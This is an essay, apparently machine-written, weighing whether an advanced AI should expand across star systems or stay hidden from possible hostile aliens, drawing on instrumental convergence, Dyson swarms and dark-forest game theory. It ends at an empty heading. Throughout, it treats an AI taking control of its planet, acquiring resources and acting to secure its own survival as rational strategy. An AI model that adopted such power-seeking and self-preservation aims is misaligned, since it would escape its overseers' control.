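# Concealment versus expansion as security strategies for an advanced AI

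## The choice between expanding and staying hidden

An artificial intelligence that faced no danger on its own planet still could not rule out danger from technological agents around other stars. If any existed, it would not know how strong they were or what they wanted. It could protect itself in two broad ways. It could expand, taking control of matter and energy beyond its home star system, so that it had more to defend itself with and no enemy could destroy it by attacking a single place. Or it could hide, keeping the chance of detection low, which would require it to leave energy unused, forgo growth or work to cover its traces. These strategies conflict because anything that uses energy gives off heat, structures that collect a star's light also block it, and distant observers can see a spreading settlement before it reaches them.

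A biological civilisation would face the same choice, and most of the literature is about civilisations, so "agent" here means either an AI or a biological civilisation. Nobody has found any alien technology, so the whole argument depends on whether hostile agents exist, are close enough to notice a newcomer, and could act against it.

### Why an AI might want more than one planet

The usual reason for expecting an AI to expand is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share certain subgoals because those subgoals help achieve almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). These subgoals include acquiring resources and surviving, because an agent that wants something to happen next century can usually do more about it if it still exists then.

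Bostrom argued that a superintelligence (an AI whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) would have two reasons to acquire more resources than it needed to run its own mind, even if it had no interest in status, which partly drives people to accumulate wealth. First, mature technology could turn raw matter and energy into nearly anything, including more computation, spare copies of the system and "perimeter defenses". Second, acquiring further resources would take far less effort once the agent could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. The agent would need only one successful launch, because the probe would mine material at a star and build more probes, which would do the same at the next stars.

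His most telling example is an AI that cares only about its home planet but still has a use for the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers there to work out better ways of using the planet, and surround the planet with ever stronger defences. Each addition would help less than the one before but also take fewer resources, so the process might never stop. Impatience would not stop it either, since an agent that gives little weight to what a probe will bring in a hundred million years gives equally little weight to the resources used to launch it then. The result would be a sphere of infrastructure growing at some fraction of the speed of light.

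Bostrom made this argument for a "singleton", an agent without significant rivals, and assumed that the universe to be colonised has no other intelligent life, so the perimeter in his example guards only against natural hazards. He acknowledged that a late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. For superintelligences that are unsure whether powerful rivals exist, he wrote, the reasons for acquiring resources are "complicated by strategic considerations in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". He did not explore the question further. The subject here is whether more resources still make an agent safer when getting them makes it easier to find.

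Bostrom returned to the idea of an inhabited cosmos much later, in the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that very powerful agents probably exist somewhere in all of reality, for instance because the universe may be infinite, but that aliens within the observable universe are far from certain and arguably not even likely. He focuses more on conduct than defence, advising that a new superintelligence should respect whatever norms older powers have settled on and approach those powers with humility. How to stay safe from neighbours who have no such norms remains an open question.

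The instrumental convergence thesis has critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes whether power would help many agents reach their goals, whether they will pursue it, and how far they will go to get it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He is criticising the argument that AI will disempower humanity, but the same distinctions apply to expansion across a galaxy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but limited predictive value, though more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that suspects it has older and stronger neighbours is not in that position. Instrumental convergence is therefore best read as an account of what an agent would have reason to do, other things being equal.

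The drawbacks of expansion matter most for an agent with a bounded goal, one that limited resources can satisfy fully or almost fully. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck the count, but Bostrom adds that this holds only if the extra resources have no relevant drawback. Provoking possible enemies would be one. If the AI already puts its chance of failure at one in a million, expansion can improve its prospects by at most that much. It should therefore not expand if doing so visibly would add more than one in a million to its risk of being attacked and losing the paperclips. Expansion is the better choice if the new defences would remove more danger than they attract.

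### What a large user of energy gives away

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the best-known sign of expansion in 1960. He reasoned that a species whose energy use kept growing might end up surrounding its star with collectors. According to *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020), he had in mind a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, now often called a Dyson swarm. Popular culture made this into a solid shell, which Dyson called "mechanically impossible". *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that a swarm could accumulate without anyone planning it, as many independent groups each built collectors to meet their own growing demand.

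A swarm that absorbs a star's light must get rid of the energy it absorbs, whatever the collectors are for, just as a computer that draws 100 watts warms its room by 100 watts. The energy normally leaves as waste heat in the form of infrared light. Dyson expected this heat to appear at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, in the mid-infrared. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) describes one alternative to releasing waste heat, in which the swarm sends the energy out of the system in an orderly form such as radio waves.

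The Kardashev scale gives a sense of the amounts. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while working out how much power an alien civilisation could put into a radio transmitter, according to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), so it has been tied to detection from the start. His Type I stood near the level of Earth at the time, Type II commands the energy of its own star, and Type III has energy on the scale of its own galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous. With power *P* in watts, a civilisation's rating is

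*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

which puts Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 2 at 10²⁶ and Type 3 at 10³⁶. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) places Earth at about 0.72, or some 16 trillion watts. A Type 2 agent would use, and in the end radiate, about six trillion times as much.

Astronomers call any observable sign of technology a technosignature, unless living things without technology could also produce it. Infrared light from a swarm would qualify. So would trichlorofluoromethane, a refrigerant with no known natural source, in a distant planet's atmosphere. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the promising gases to look for. Neither sign requires a wish to communicate, and either could outlast the agent that made it, so concealment can only be a matter of degree. The computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) makes this a premise of his model in *First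 Attack, Final Offensive*, where whatever an agent knows or can do takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero, and is therefore detectable even if nobody has detected it.

Expansion adds another sign that observers could detect: the expansion front, the moving edge of the region the agent has reached. If a front crosses a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide at a tenth of the speed of light, it takes a million years to reach the far side. Light from its starting point takes 100,000 years, so observers there get up to 900,000 years of warning. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 11,000 years. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) covers this same range of speeds for expansion between galaxies. The model in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) includes a delay between the passing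 of the front and the first changes an outsider could observe. Each year of delay shortens the warning by a year, so a delay of 12,000 years would eliminate it in the faster case.

### Why neighbours cannot simply agree to leave each other alone

An agent that expands only to be safe may still look like a threat. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argued that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size also threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Defensive expansion also tends to create a need for more expansion. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that the "gateways of India" which Britain had to guard kept moving further away from India. Bostrom's perimeter would grow in much the same way,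 with each expansion protecting what the last one acquired.

Jervis contrasted such cases with a householder who puts bars on the windows and avoids dark streets, precautions that alarm only criminals. Concealment seems more like these precautions than like the navy, which is part of its appeal.

States ease the dilemma by inspecting each other's weapons and by dealing with each other repeatedly, so that cheating has later consequences. Distance undermines both remedies. An observer 100 light-years away who looks at Earth in 2026 sees the Earth of 1926, without nuclear weapons, satellites or electronic computers, and a reply sent at once would arrive in 2126. The observer can learn little about the other side's current capabilities from information that old. Friendly messages don't solve the problem, since a hostile agent would send them too, and no court has the power to punish either side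 for breaking an agreement.

How much delay matters depends on patience. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal treatment of the conjecture that civilisations stay silent because any that is noticed risks destruction, works out the condition. Let *w* be what each side gains per round from mutual restraint, *g* what a side gains by striking a restrained neighbour, and *p* what each gets when both strike, with *p* < *w* < *g*. If each side answers any strike by striking for ever after, restraint pays as long as

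*rτ* ≤ ln[(*g* − *p*) / (*g* − *w*)],

where *τ* is the round-trip delay and *r* the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Put in illustrative payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 for *p*, *w* and *g*, and the right-hand side is about 0.69. For neighbours 100 light-years apart, restraint then requires a discount rate below about 0.35 per cent a year; at 10,000 light-years the limit is a hundred times lower. No human government plans on that basis. An AI might, and a patient enough one would escape part of the problem. The formula also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, which is exactly what a successful first strike would prevent.

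### Broadcasting, growing and striking

Arguments about aliens often run together three decisions that an agent can take separately.

Broadcasting means deliberately sending signals for others to find. When humans do it, it is called METI, short for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence. The messages sent from the Arecibo radio telescope are an example. An agent can stop broadcasting at any time and loses only the possible benefits of contact. But a Dyson swarm would still give off waste heat with every transmitter switched off.

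Expanding may reveal far more than sending a message would, and it is also harder to prevent. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) notes that a civilisation stays small only if all its members agree to, whereas a single launch of a fast, self-copying craft is enough to start it spreading. A lone AI in firm control of its planet could stay small more easily than a population could, but it would still lose room to expand if others did not wait. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) calculates that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding neighbour means some limit on the observer's own future expansion.

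An agent can strike another only after locating it. In Dam's analysis, the agent then chooses whether to strike, collaborate or do neither, and his central point is that it can never know that its list of neighbours is complete. An unseen agent may witness the attack and respond. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments he examined leave out this possibility because they fix the set of players in advance. A strike may therefore expose an agent that was trying to stay hidden, so a good reason to hide is not necessarily a good reason to attack. *Dark Forest Theory* also separates hiding from attacking, though by a different argument. Its conditions for silence are undemanding, but it finds striking first safer only when strikes usually succeed.

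The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, shows how easily the decisions to hide and to expand get mixed together. He treats the arguments for hiding and for colonising the galaxy as reasons to fear an alien AI. He advises humanity to keep growing until it can expand into the galaxy, and meanwhile to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. Growth is compatible with radio silence, but expanding without looking expansive works only if growth on that scale can be kept out of sight.

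That possibility accounts for the third position in the debate, quiet expansion. Some writers say an agent should expand, because whoever controls the neighbourhood is hardest to overcome. Naudé quotes James Miller and D. Felton, who call colonising it a possible "prudent means of self-defense". Others say the agent should hide, because no defence is certain against an enemy of unknown strength. Quiet expansion tries to combine the two by spreading to other star systems while avoiding or postponing anything visible from afar.

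Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether physics allows a large user of energy to cool, redirect or postpone its heat, since without some way of doing so an AI could expand only very modestly while staying hidden. Another is what astronomers' surveys would have detected if it were there, which bears on whether there is anyone to hide from. Whether detection leads to attack depends on how often strikes succeed across light-years and whether attackers fear witnesses. An agent whose planet has long shown signs of life or industry must also consider whether it is too late to hide. How much an AI gives up by hiding then depends on its goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would give up nearly all of them by staying small and dark, while one that wants only 32 would give up almost nothing.

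## The case for expanding to be safe

Even an agent that is not greedy and has no hostile neighbours today can have a reason to expand. Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, argued that even a species with no wish to leave home has such a reason. In a passage quoted by Naudé, they warn that a civilisation that leaves its neighbourhood unsettled may lose valuable resources to others and eventually fall to them. They argue that even a peaceful species should recognise that evolution could easily produce "an imperialistic or xenocidal race" on some distant planet. They add that at least a few aliens would probably want to interfere with other species, perhaps to help or harm them, or to spread a religion.

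The argument depends on the most dangerous alien race, so it can hold even if most aliens are harmless. If each of 1,000 inhabited planets had a one in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous race, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent. But nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are, and Earth may be the only one within reach.

Miller, an economist, also disputes the suggestion that advanced minds would lose interest in space and retire into virtual worlds. He argues that any simulation runs on a physical server, which a visitor could smash. His argument appears in Speculative Nonfiction's *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future of Humanity* (2020), an account of a talk that he checked before publication. An AI would have the same vulnerability from the start, since it also runs on physical hardware.

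This gives an agent a reason to prepare for trouble. Whether it should prepare by settling other stars depends on how the settlements would affect its safety.

### Spreading out so that no single strike is fatal

The simplest benefit of expansion is dispersal. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) presents the moral argument that humans have a duty to ensure their own survival, and perhaps that of other life from Earth, and that in the long run they can do so only by exploring space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) points out that a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy a civilisation that occupies only a few stars, and that one confined to a single galaxy could still destroy itself in a war.

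If a disaster had a one in ten chance of destroying any given settlement, and disasters struck each settlement independently, six settlements would cut the chance of losing everything to one in a million. An enemy is more dangerous than a supernova because it can destroy one settlement and then search for the other five, so dispersal protects against attack only if the attacker cannot find or reach all six.

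Spreading out should take fewer resources for an AI than for a biological species. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond using two kinds of carbon atom as binary digits could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram, about 20 times one estimate of all the world's data at the time. They assume that a 30-gram machine could carry an AI, land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Their upper limit for the machine's mass is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

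They propose taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm that would power the launches. The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Energy from the panels would lift material into space, where machines would turn it into more collectors, which would send back more energy. They find that if each batch took five years to process, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

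The swarm could then launch probes at every galaxy within reach. The table shows how long this would take if the swarm did nothing else, captured a third of the Sun's output, and lost half of that energy in the launchers. The masses in the table are for probes carrying the 30-gram machine.

| How the probe brakes | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
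|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Nearly all of a probe's launch mass is needed for braking. A probe with a fission rocket needs about 31 tonnes at launch to bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them, which suits only the most distant targets. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space contained ten times as many large dust grains, probes would struggle to get beyond our local group of galaxies. An agent that only wanted to be safe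 could limit its expansion to one galaxy, where travel between stars requires much lower speeds.

Expansion would not protect against dangers that the settlers themselves could create. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay (a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy whatever it reached). Any of these might ruin a whole galaxy, and each independent settlement adds another party that could trigger one.

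A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could permanently reduce the risk of total extinction to zero. But a disaster spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower probe, unless the expansion of the universe had already carried the probe out of reach. The same commenter notes that our local group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years. Spreading across one galaxy would therefore not protect an agent from such disasters, though spreading between galaxies eventually might.

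### Industry, lookouts and occupied ground

A Dyson swarm could power weapons, shields and computers as well as launches, which gives practical support to Bostrom's argument for acquiring resources. Another commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thinks a civilisation with even one swarm would be virtually invulnerable to extinction unless known physics is deeply wrong. But the outcome of a war depends on relative strength, and an attacker might have a thousand swarms.

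Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, suggests that territory may be easier to hold than to take, because a defender that can convert matter into energy can burn its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader worse off than if it had stayed at home. He therefore assumes that nobody can profitably seize what another has claimed. He allows an exception for an invader that wants something other than resources. A xenocidal race would be such an invader, and a defender that destroyed its own resources would help it rather than deter it.

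Outposts could also serve as lookouts. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) argues from instrumental convergence that an advanced civilisation would want to remove threats to its existence and gather strategic information. In another paper, Lane expects the most serious threats to come from other civilisations.

The faster an attack travels, the less warning a lookout can give. Suppose a lookout 50 light-years from home sees a hostile craft pass on its way there. The lookout's message takes 50 years to arrive. A craft travelling at half the speed of light takes 100 years, which leaves 50 years to prepare. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the craft arrives about six months after the message.

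The agent could also occupy territory to keep it from later rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe alone, but fear that someone else will seize galaxies and use them against the rest. Each knows that the others may be thinking the same way, and that anything one of them does in defence can be an attack from another's point of view. They conclude that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first". The occupier would not have to use the territory. It could leave "police probes" there that would act only if somebody else tried to build.

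This strategy works only for whoever expands first, and an agent from Earth may be late. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three-quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. They also calculate that probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. If expansion takes as few resources as they think, any much older civilisation that wanted to expand for safety has probably done so already. If there is no older civilisation, the newcomer has much less to fear for now. Occupying territory therefore makes most sense against enemies that do not exist yet or have only just appeared, and Miller and Felton's warning fits that case well.

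### Who wins a race for territory

Sandberg works out what decides such a race when two groups start from the same place at the same time. Suppose a group makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Now let both groups build probes with a total mass of 0.4 units. A group that owns one unit has *f* = 0.4, and its probes travel at 92 per cent of the speed of light. A group that owns half a unit has *f* = 0.8 and manages only 60 per cent. The richer group reaches a star 100 light-years away in 109 years, and the poorer one takes 167.

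The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets. If the richer group sees this, it can do the same and still win. Sandberg concludes that the group with the most resources wins "unless it is surprised", and he notes that the weaker side may want to launch early and in secret. So concealment has some value even in a race that the richer group would normally win.

A group can also overtake a faster rival by gathering resources nearby before it launches. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group spends 80 per cent of a solar system's resources on reaching a destination 200 light-years away, and arrives in 240 years. A second group, whose probes manage only 55 per cent of the speed of light, would take 361 years by the direct route. It can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby space and pools the resources there, which the first group ignored, for one fast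 launch. To win, it must gather for between seven and 40 years, because a shorter time yields too few resources and a longer one gives the first group too great a lead.

Waiting for better technology can also be worthwhile. On a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, going faster by one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. But a commenter on *To reduce astronomical waste*, a post in favour of taking time before expanding, points out that latecomers may find the space around them occupied by others who can block their probes or prevent them from launching any.

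None of this shows that a rich newcomer would beat an alien rival, because the rival could be closer to the stars in question or have started earlier. A neighbour 100 light-years away would normally reach its own nearest stars first, even if it were much poorer. One that set out a million years ago at half the speed of light could already have crossed the galaxy. For a race against aliens, Sandberg recommends focusing on the distance at which the agent expects to meet them. Space much closer than that contains less and will probably stay unclaimed for a while, and space much further away will probably be taken.

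### Does it follow that humanity should hurry?

Naudé bases practical advice on the danger of alien AI. He thinks AI on Earth will eventually surpass humans and spread, and he sees no reason Earth should be special, so he expects any advanced aliens we meet to be AIs. He gives two arguments for fearing them.

According to the dark forest hypothesis, no civilisation can be sure what another intends, or that a weaker one will not suddenly overtake it. In a game that models this, an alien that hears from Earth can remove a possible future enemy without losing anything. The alien therefore strikes, so Earth does best to stay silent.

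Naudé's second argument is what he calls the "Galactic Colonization Imperative". He takes Miller and Felton's point about self-defence and adds that a single planet's resources eventually limit growth and that natural selection may favour civilisations that spread. An alien AI would thus have a reason to take Earth before humans could expand from it. Naudé admits that both arguments may project human habits onto machines. AIs that did not evolve by competing might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other.

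He therefore wants humanity to continue its economic growth and also to develop AI faster, so that it can detect and resist alien AIs. He argues that advanced AI would give humanity at least a small chance of survival, and that without it humanity may eventually fall to an alien AI.

At most, this is a reason to build advanced AI eventually. Naudé thinks some aliens may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years, and building AI 50 years sooner would close less than a millionth of that gap. He also cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years, so a century spent making AI safer would be a negligible delay. He accepts that nobody has solved the problem of aligning an AI's goals with human ones, and he suggests that AI may be what destroys civilisations before they spread. Hurrying would therefore increase a near danger to reduce one that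 is probably remote. According to Speculative Nonfiction, Miller, whose argument Naudé relies on, puts the risk of extinction by aliens over the next few centuries below the risks from bioterrorism and from an intelligence singularity, meaning a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

Even if a hidden neighbour might strike much sooner, as Naudé could reply, a few extra decades of progress would help little against an attacker so far ahead, and faster growth would make Earth easier to notice. The case for settling other stars is stronger for an AI that already exists, because it does not depend on rushing the AI's creation.

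### Provoking the attack

Naudé took his advice not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation from *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011), which warns that aliens might strike humanity before it grew into a threat. Even unselfish aliens that valued all civilisations equally might destroy a fast-growing one to protect the others. They would be most likely to do it early, since a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues do not estimate how probable any of this is, so they identify a risk of expansion without showing that it outweighs the benefit. Their warning still undermines Armstrong and Sandberg's "always", because grabbing the universe first does not minimise risk if doing so provokes an attack.

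An expander could answer that if the danger is greatest at the beginning, it should get through the beginning quickly. Its chance of doing so depends on how far away the neighbours are. Suppose its first probes leave at half the speed of light just as its activity becomes visible. A neighbour 100 light-years away sees this a century later, and even a strike at nearly the speed of light takes another century to arrive. By then the probes have been travelling for 200 years and may have settled stars up to 100 light-years away in every direction. With a neighbour ten light-years away, the expander has only 20 years, enough to reach a handful of stars. If the neighbour already has police probes in the solar system, the expander may have no time.

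### Copies that become rivals

Expansion could also create the enemies it was meant to guard against. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so settlements that begin as copies of one agent may become competitors. The economist Robin Hanson argued that settlers moving in short hops would evolve towards rapid expansion that leaves nothing for later, since the fastest spreaders in each generation would found the most new colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that their method avoids most of this, because probes sent directly to distant galaxies, and from there to the stars within them, can reach almost everything in two or three generations, too few for selection to change the probes much. They also suggest that a single decision-maker could fix the probes' programming permanently.

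Even with few generations of settlements, a single settlement could change its aims over a million years, and one clever enough to take apart planets might find a way around its original instructions. The number of settlements also matters. The fission-rocket plan covers 116 million galaxies, so a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 116 rivals, each with the resources of a whole galaxy. A speaker in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recommends working out what should hold for all our descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet. An AI could do this more thoroughly than humans by testing its copies before releasing them, but it could not recall them afterwards.

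### Goals that rule expansion out

Some agents would not want to expand. An AI's designers might confine it to the solar system, or give it goals that favour using few resources or leaving other worlds untouched. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that a whole population would maintain such restraint. They name human groups that would already start settling space if they could, including some religious groups, the British Interplanetary Society and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe. As a civilisation's energy supply grows, each of these groups gets closer to being able to launch on its own.

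A single AI in control of its planet would have no such dissenters. Miller and Felton's argument can still apply to it, depending on its goal. An AI that wants as many worlds as possible to stay untouched may have a reason to post guards on a few of them, because a later arrival might strip them all. An AI with an absolute rule against leaving the solar system could not do this, even if it expected to lose everything by staying.

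## The case for staying hidden

Hiding suits an agent that expects to lose a fight, and a newcomer should probably expect to lose. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) reasons that if life is common, a typical species should assume that some others are more advanced and would beat it. Even if an attack is unlikely, it would probably cause extinction, and new habitats may not be worth that risk. An AI that had just taken control of its planet would be in this position even if it were far more capable than anything else there.

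### Deadly probes and dark forests

The argument grew out of attempts to explain why nobody has seen any aliens. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) points out that if ships can settle other stars at speeds well below that of light, spacefaring species or their machines should have filled the Galaxy by now. This might take about 60 million years, according to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the paper.

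One explanation Brin considered for the silence was "deadly probes". If even one species in 10,000 were paranoid or xenophobic enough to release self-copying machines that hunted everyone else, the machines could destroy each new civilisation soon after it discovered radio. Others might then take care not to leak radio waves. Many explanations of the silence require every species to behave the same way, but this one requires only one hostile species and effective machines. In a closing passage reprinted by Science Frontiers, Brin also makes a gentler suggestion, comparing the silence to that of a nursery, where adults speak softly to avoid disturbing an infant.

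Robin Hanson sketched the strategic problem in 1996, in a mailing-list thread called *low profile*. A new civilisation knows that its early radio signals are spreading at the speed of light and may bring destroyers back nearly as fast. Some of its members might therefore want to flee as fast as they could and avoid signalling home afterwards. In a reply, Bishop (1996) quotes Hanson's remark that the best science fiction writers already liked the idea of life everywhere "trying to play dead".

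The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave the idea its best-known form in *The Dark Forest* (2008). The novel starts from two axioms. Survival is the primary need of civilisation, and civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Liu then adds two ideas:

- **The chain of suspicion.** Suppose two civilisations are both peaceful. Neither can be sure that the other is. Even if one of them could somehow tell, the other might still strike because it was afraid, or because it thought its neighbour was afraid of it.
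- **The technological explosion.** A weak civilisation may become a strong one in less time than it takes to exchange messages. If its capabilities grew by 2 per cent a year, a neighbour 100 light-years away would find it about 52 times as strong by the end of a single 200-year exchange, and a sudden breakthrough could add far more.

Liu's civilisations therefore behave like armed hunters in a dark forest. They move silently and shoot whatever they find.

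In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), Chao Yu keeps the original rule's advice to hide but rejects its advice to attack. The paper ends with a revised rule, "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks". In a passage that Dam quotes, Yu warns that unseen witnesses to an attack may come looking for the attacker. Yu concludes that a civilisation that discovers another should reduce contact with the outside rather than observe or eliminate the other.

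### Selection against the conspicuous

Kent wrote his paper in 2005, before Liu's novel appeared, and put it online in 2011 after the journal *Science* rejected it. He acknowledges that Beatriz Gato-Rivera had published similar ideas. Her Undetectability Conjecture, which she uses in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World*, is that advanced civilisations choose to remain inconspicuous.

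Kent's version of the argument does not depend on species choosing to hide. He supposes that life has evolved fairly often, that species from different planets have met fairly often, and that these meetings have often wiped out the species that were easy to notice. The survivors would then mostly be inconspicuous. Some would have hidden on purpose, while others might have lacked the initiative to advertise themselves or been so strange that nobody recognised them as alive.

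If the inhabitants of one planet cannot easily find another unless it advertises itself, staying out of the competition between planets may be the best way to avoid losing it. Many successful species on Earth live in plain view, but Kent answers that inhabited planets are probably much further apart and much harder to find than habitats on Earth.

Kent finds a problem with his own argument. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet may become conspicuous itself, because others can see that the planet has gone quiet. If this fear deters every predator, the conspicuous species survive. To resolve this, Kent supposes a mix of bold and cautious species, in which being noticed is often but not always fatal. He admits it is not evident that this outcome would be the most likely.

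In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou runs a simulation that resembles Kent's argument. Each of its 100 civilisations either broadcasts or hides. One in ten is hostile, and seven strikes in ten succeed. When a civilisation dies, a descendant of a survivor replaces it and usually copies the survivor's behaviour. In all 12 runs, the share that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less. When Ou removed the hostile civilisations and made contact valuable enough, most civilisations kept broadcasting. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but real civilisations that arose independently would not inherit their behaviour from survivors. A steady supply of new civilisations that broadcast could keep signals common even if few of them lasted.

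Hunters may also be less thorough than the argument requires. Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021) quotes a paper that found that large numbers of "prey probes" could persist throughout the Galaxy despite the predators. This weakens predation as an explanation of the silence. It also suggests that making many copies may sometimes protect an agent as well as hiding does.

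### What the two axioms leave out

Ou proves that Liu's two axioms do not imply a dark forest. In Ou's counterexample, two civilisations put survival first and share a finite universe, but each can reliably verify that the other is peaceful. Both axioms hold, yet neither civilisation has any reason to strike, and if nobody else is hostile, neither loses anything by being found. Peace can also survive if somebody enforces treaties, if defences almost always stop a strike, or if messages travel quickly enough for each side to reward the other's restraint.

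To get the full dark forest, with both silence and attacks, Ou adds five conditions:

1. Nobody can enforce agreements.
2. Messages cannot prove good intentions.
3. Signals take a long time to arrive.
4. A civilisation's capabilities can leap within that time.
5. Striking first sometimes improves the attacker's chance of survival.

To justify silence, it is enough that some agents are or may become hostile, that their strikes sometimes succeed, that broadcasting makes detection more likely, and that extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. The chain of suspicion matters only to the case for attacking. The formal model does not use Liu's second axiom, about finite matter.

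### When hiding beats broadcasting

Ou's condition for hiding compares the extra danger of being seen with what the agent gives up to avoid it. Hiding is better when

(*λ*<sub>R</sub> − *λ*<sub>H</sub>)(*ρ*<sub>D</sub> − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)*M* > *B* + *C*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *λ*<sub>R</sub> | chance that others detect the agent if it reveals itself |
| *λ*<sub>H</sub> | chance that they detect it if it hides |
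| *ρ*<sub>D</sub> | chance of extinction once detected |
| *ρ*<sub>0</sub> | chance of extinction while undetected |
| *M* | loss from extinction |
| *B* | benefits of contact |
| *C* | cost of hiding |

Suppose that whoever finds the agent has a 1 per cent chance of already being hostile, and that a finder who is not hostile has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a lethal threat before anyone can check its intentions. The combined danger is about 6 per cent, so *ρ*<sub>D</sub> is about 0.06 if strikes never fail. Suppose also that the risk while undetected is 0.01, and that the chance of detection is 0.3 for an agent that broadcasts and 0.1 for one that hides.

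The broadcaster's total risk of extinction is 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 2.5 per cent. The hider's is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 1.5 per cent. Hiding therefore lowers the risk by one percentage point, and it is the better choice if *B* and *C* together come to less than 1 per cent of *M*. If contact would be worth 0.2 per cent of *M*, the agent should hide if hiding itself means losing 0.3 per cent of *M*, but broadcast if it means losing 2 per cent.

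Some people doubt that detection is dangerous, because aliens able to reach us would have no use for our modest resources. Kent replies that great empires have often taken small territories precisely because it took them little effort. Even if a hyper-advanced species would not send its fleet to Earth, he writes, three of its bored undergraduates might come for a holiday project. Ou's calculation has a different weakness, since the 5 per cent in the example assumes that a civilisation able to destroy another will also be willing to.

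Much also depends on *M*. Ou assumes that survival matters more than anything else, so *M* is enormous, and a large enough *M* makes hiding better even if it reduces the risk only slightly. An agent that would accept some danger for the sake of other goals has a smaller *M* and may reasonably choose to be seen. In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau go further and conclude that hiding is always the better choice, but in the game that Dam describes, they assume that revealing a position invites destruction.

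### Why an AI could hide more easily

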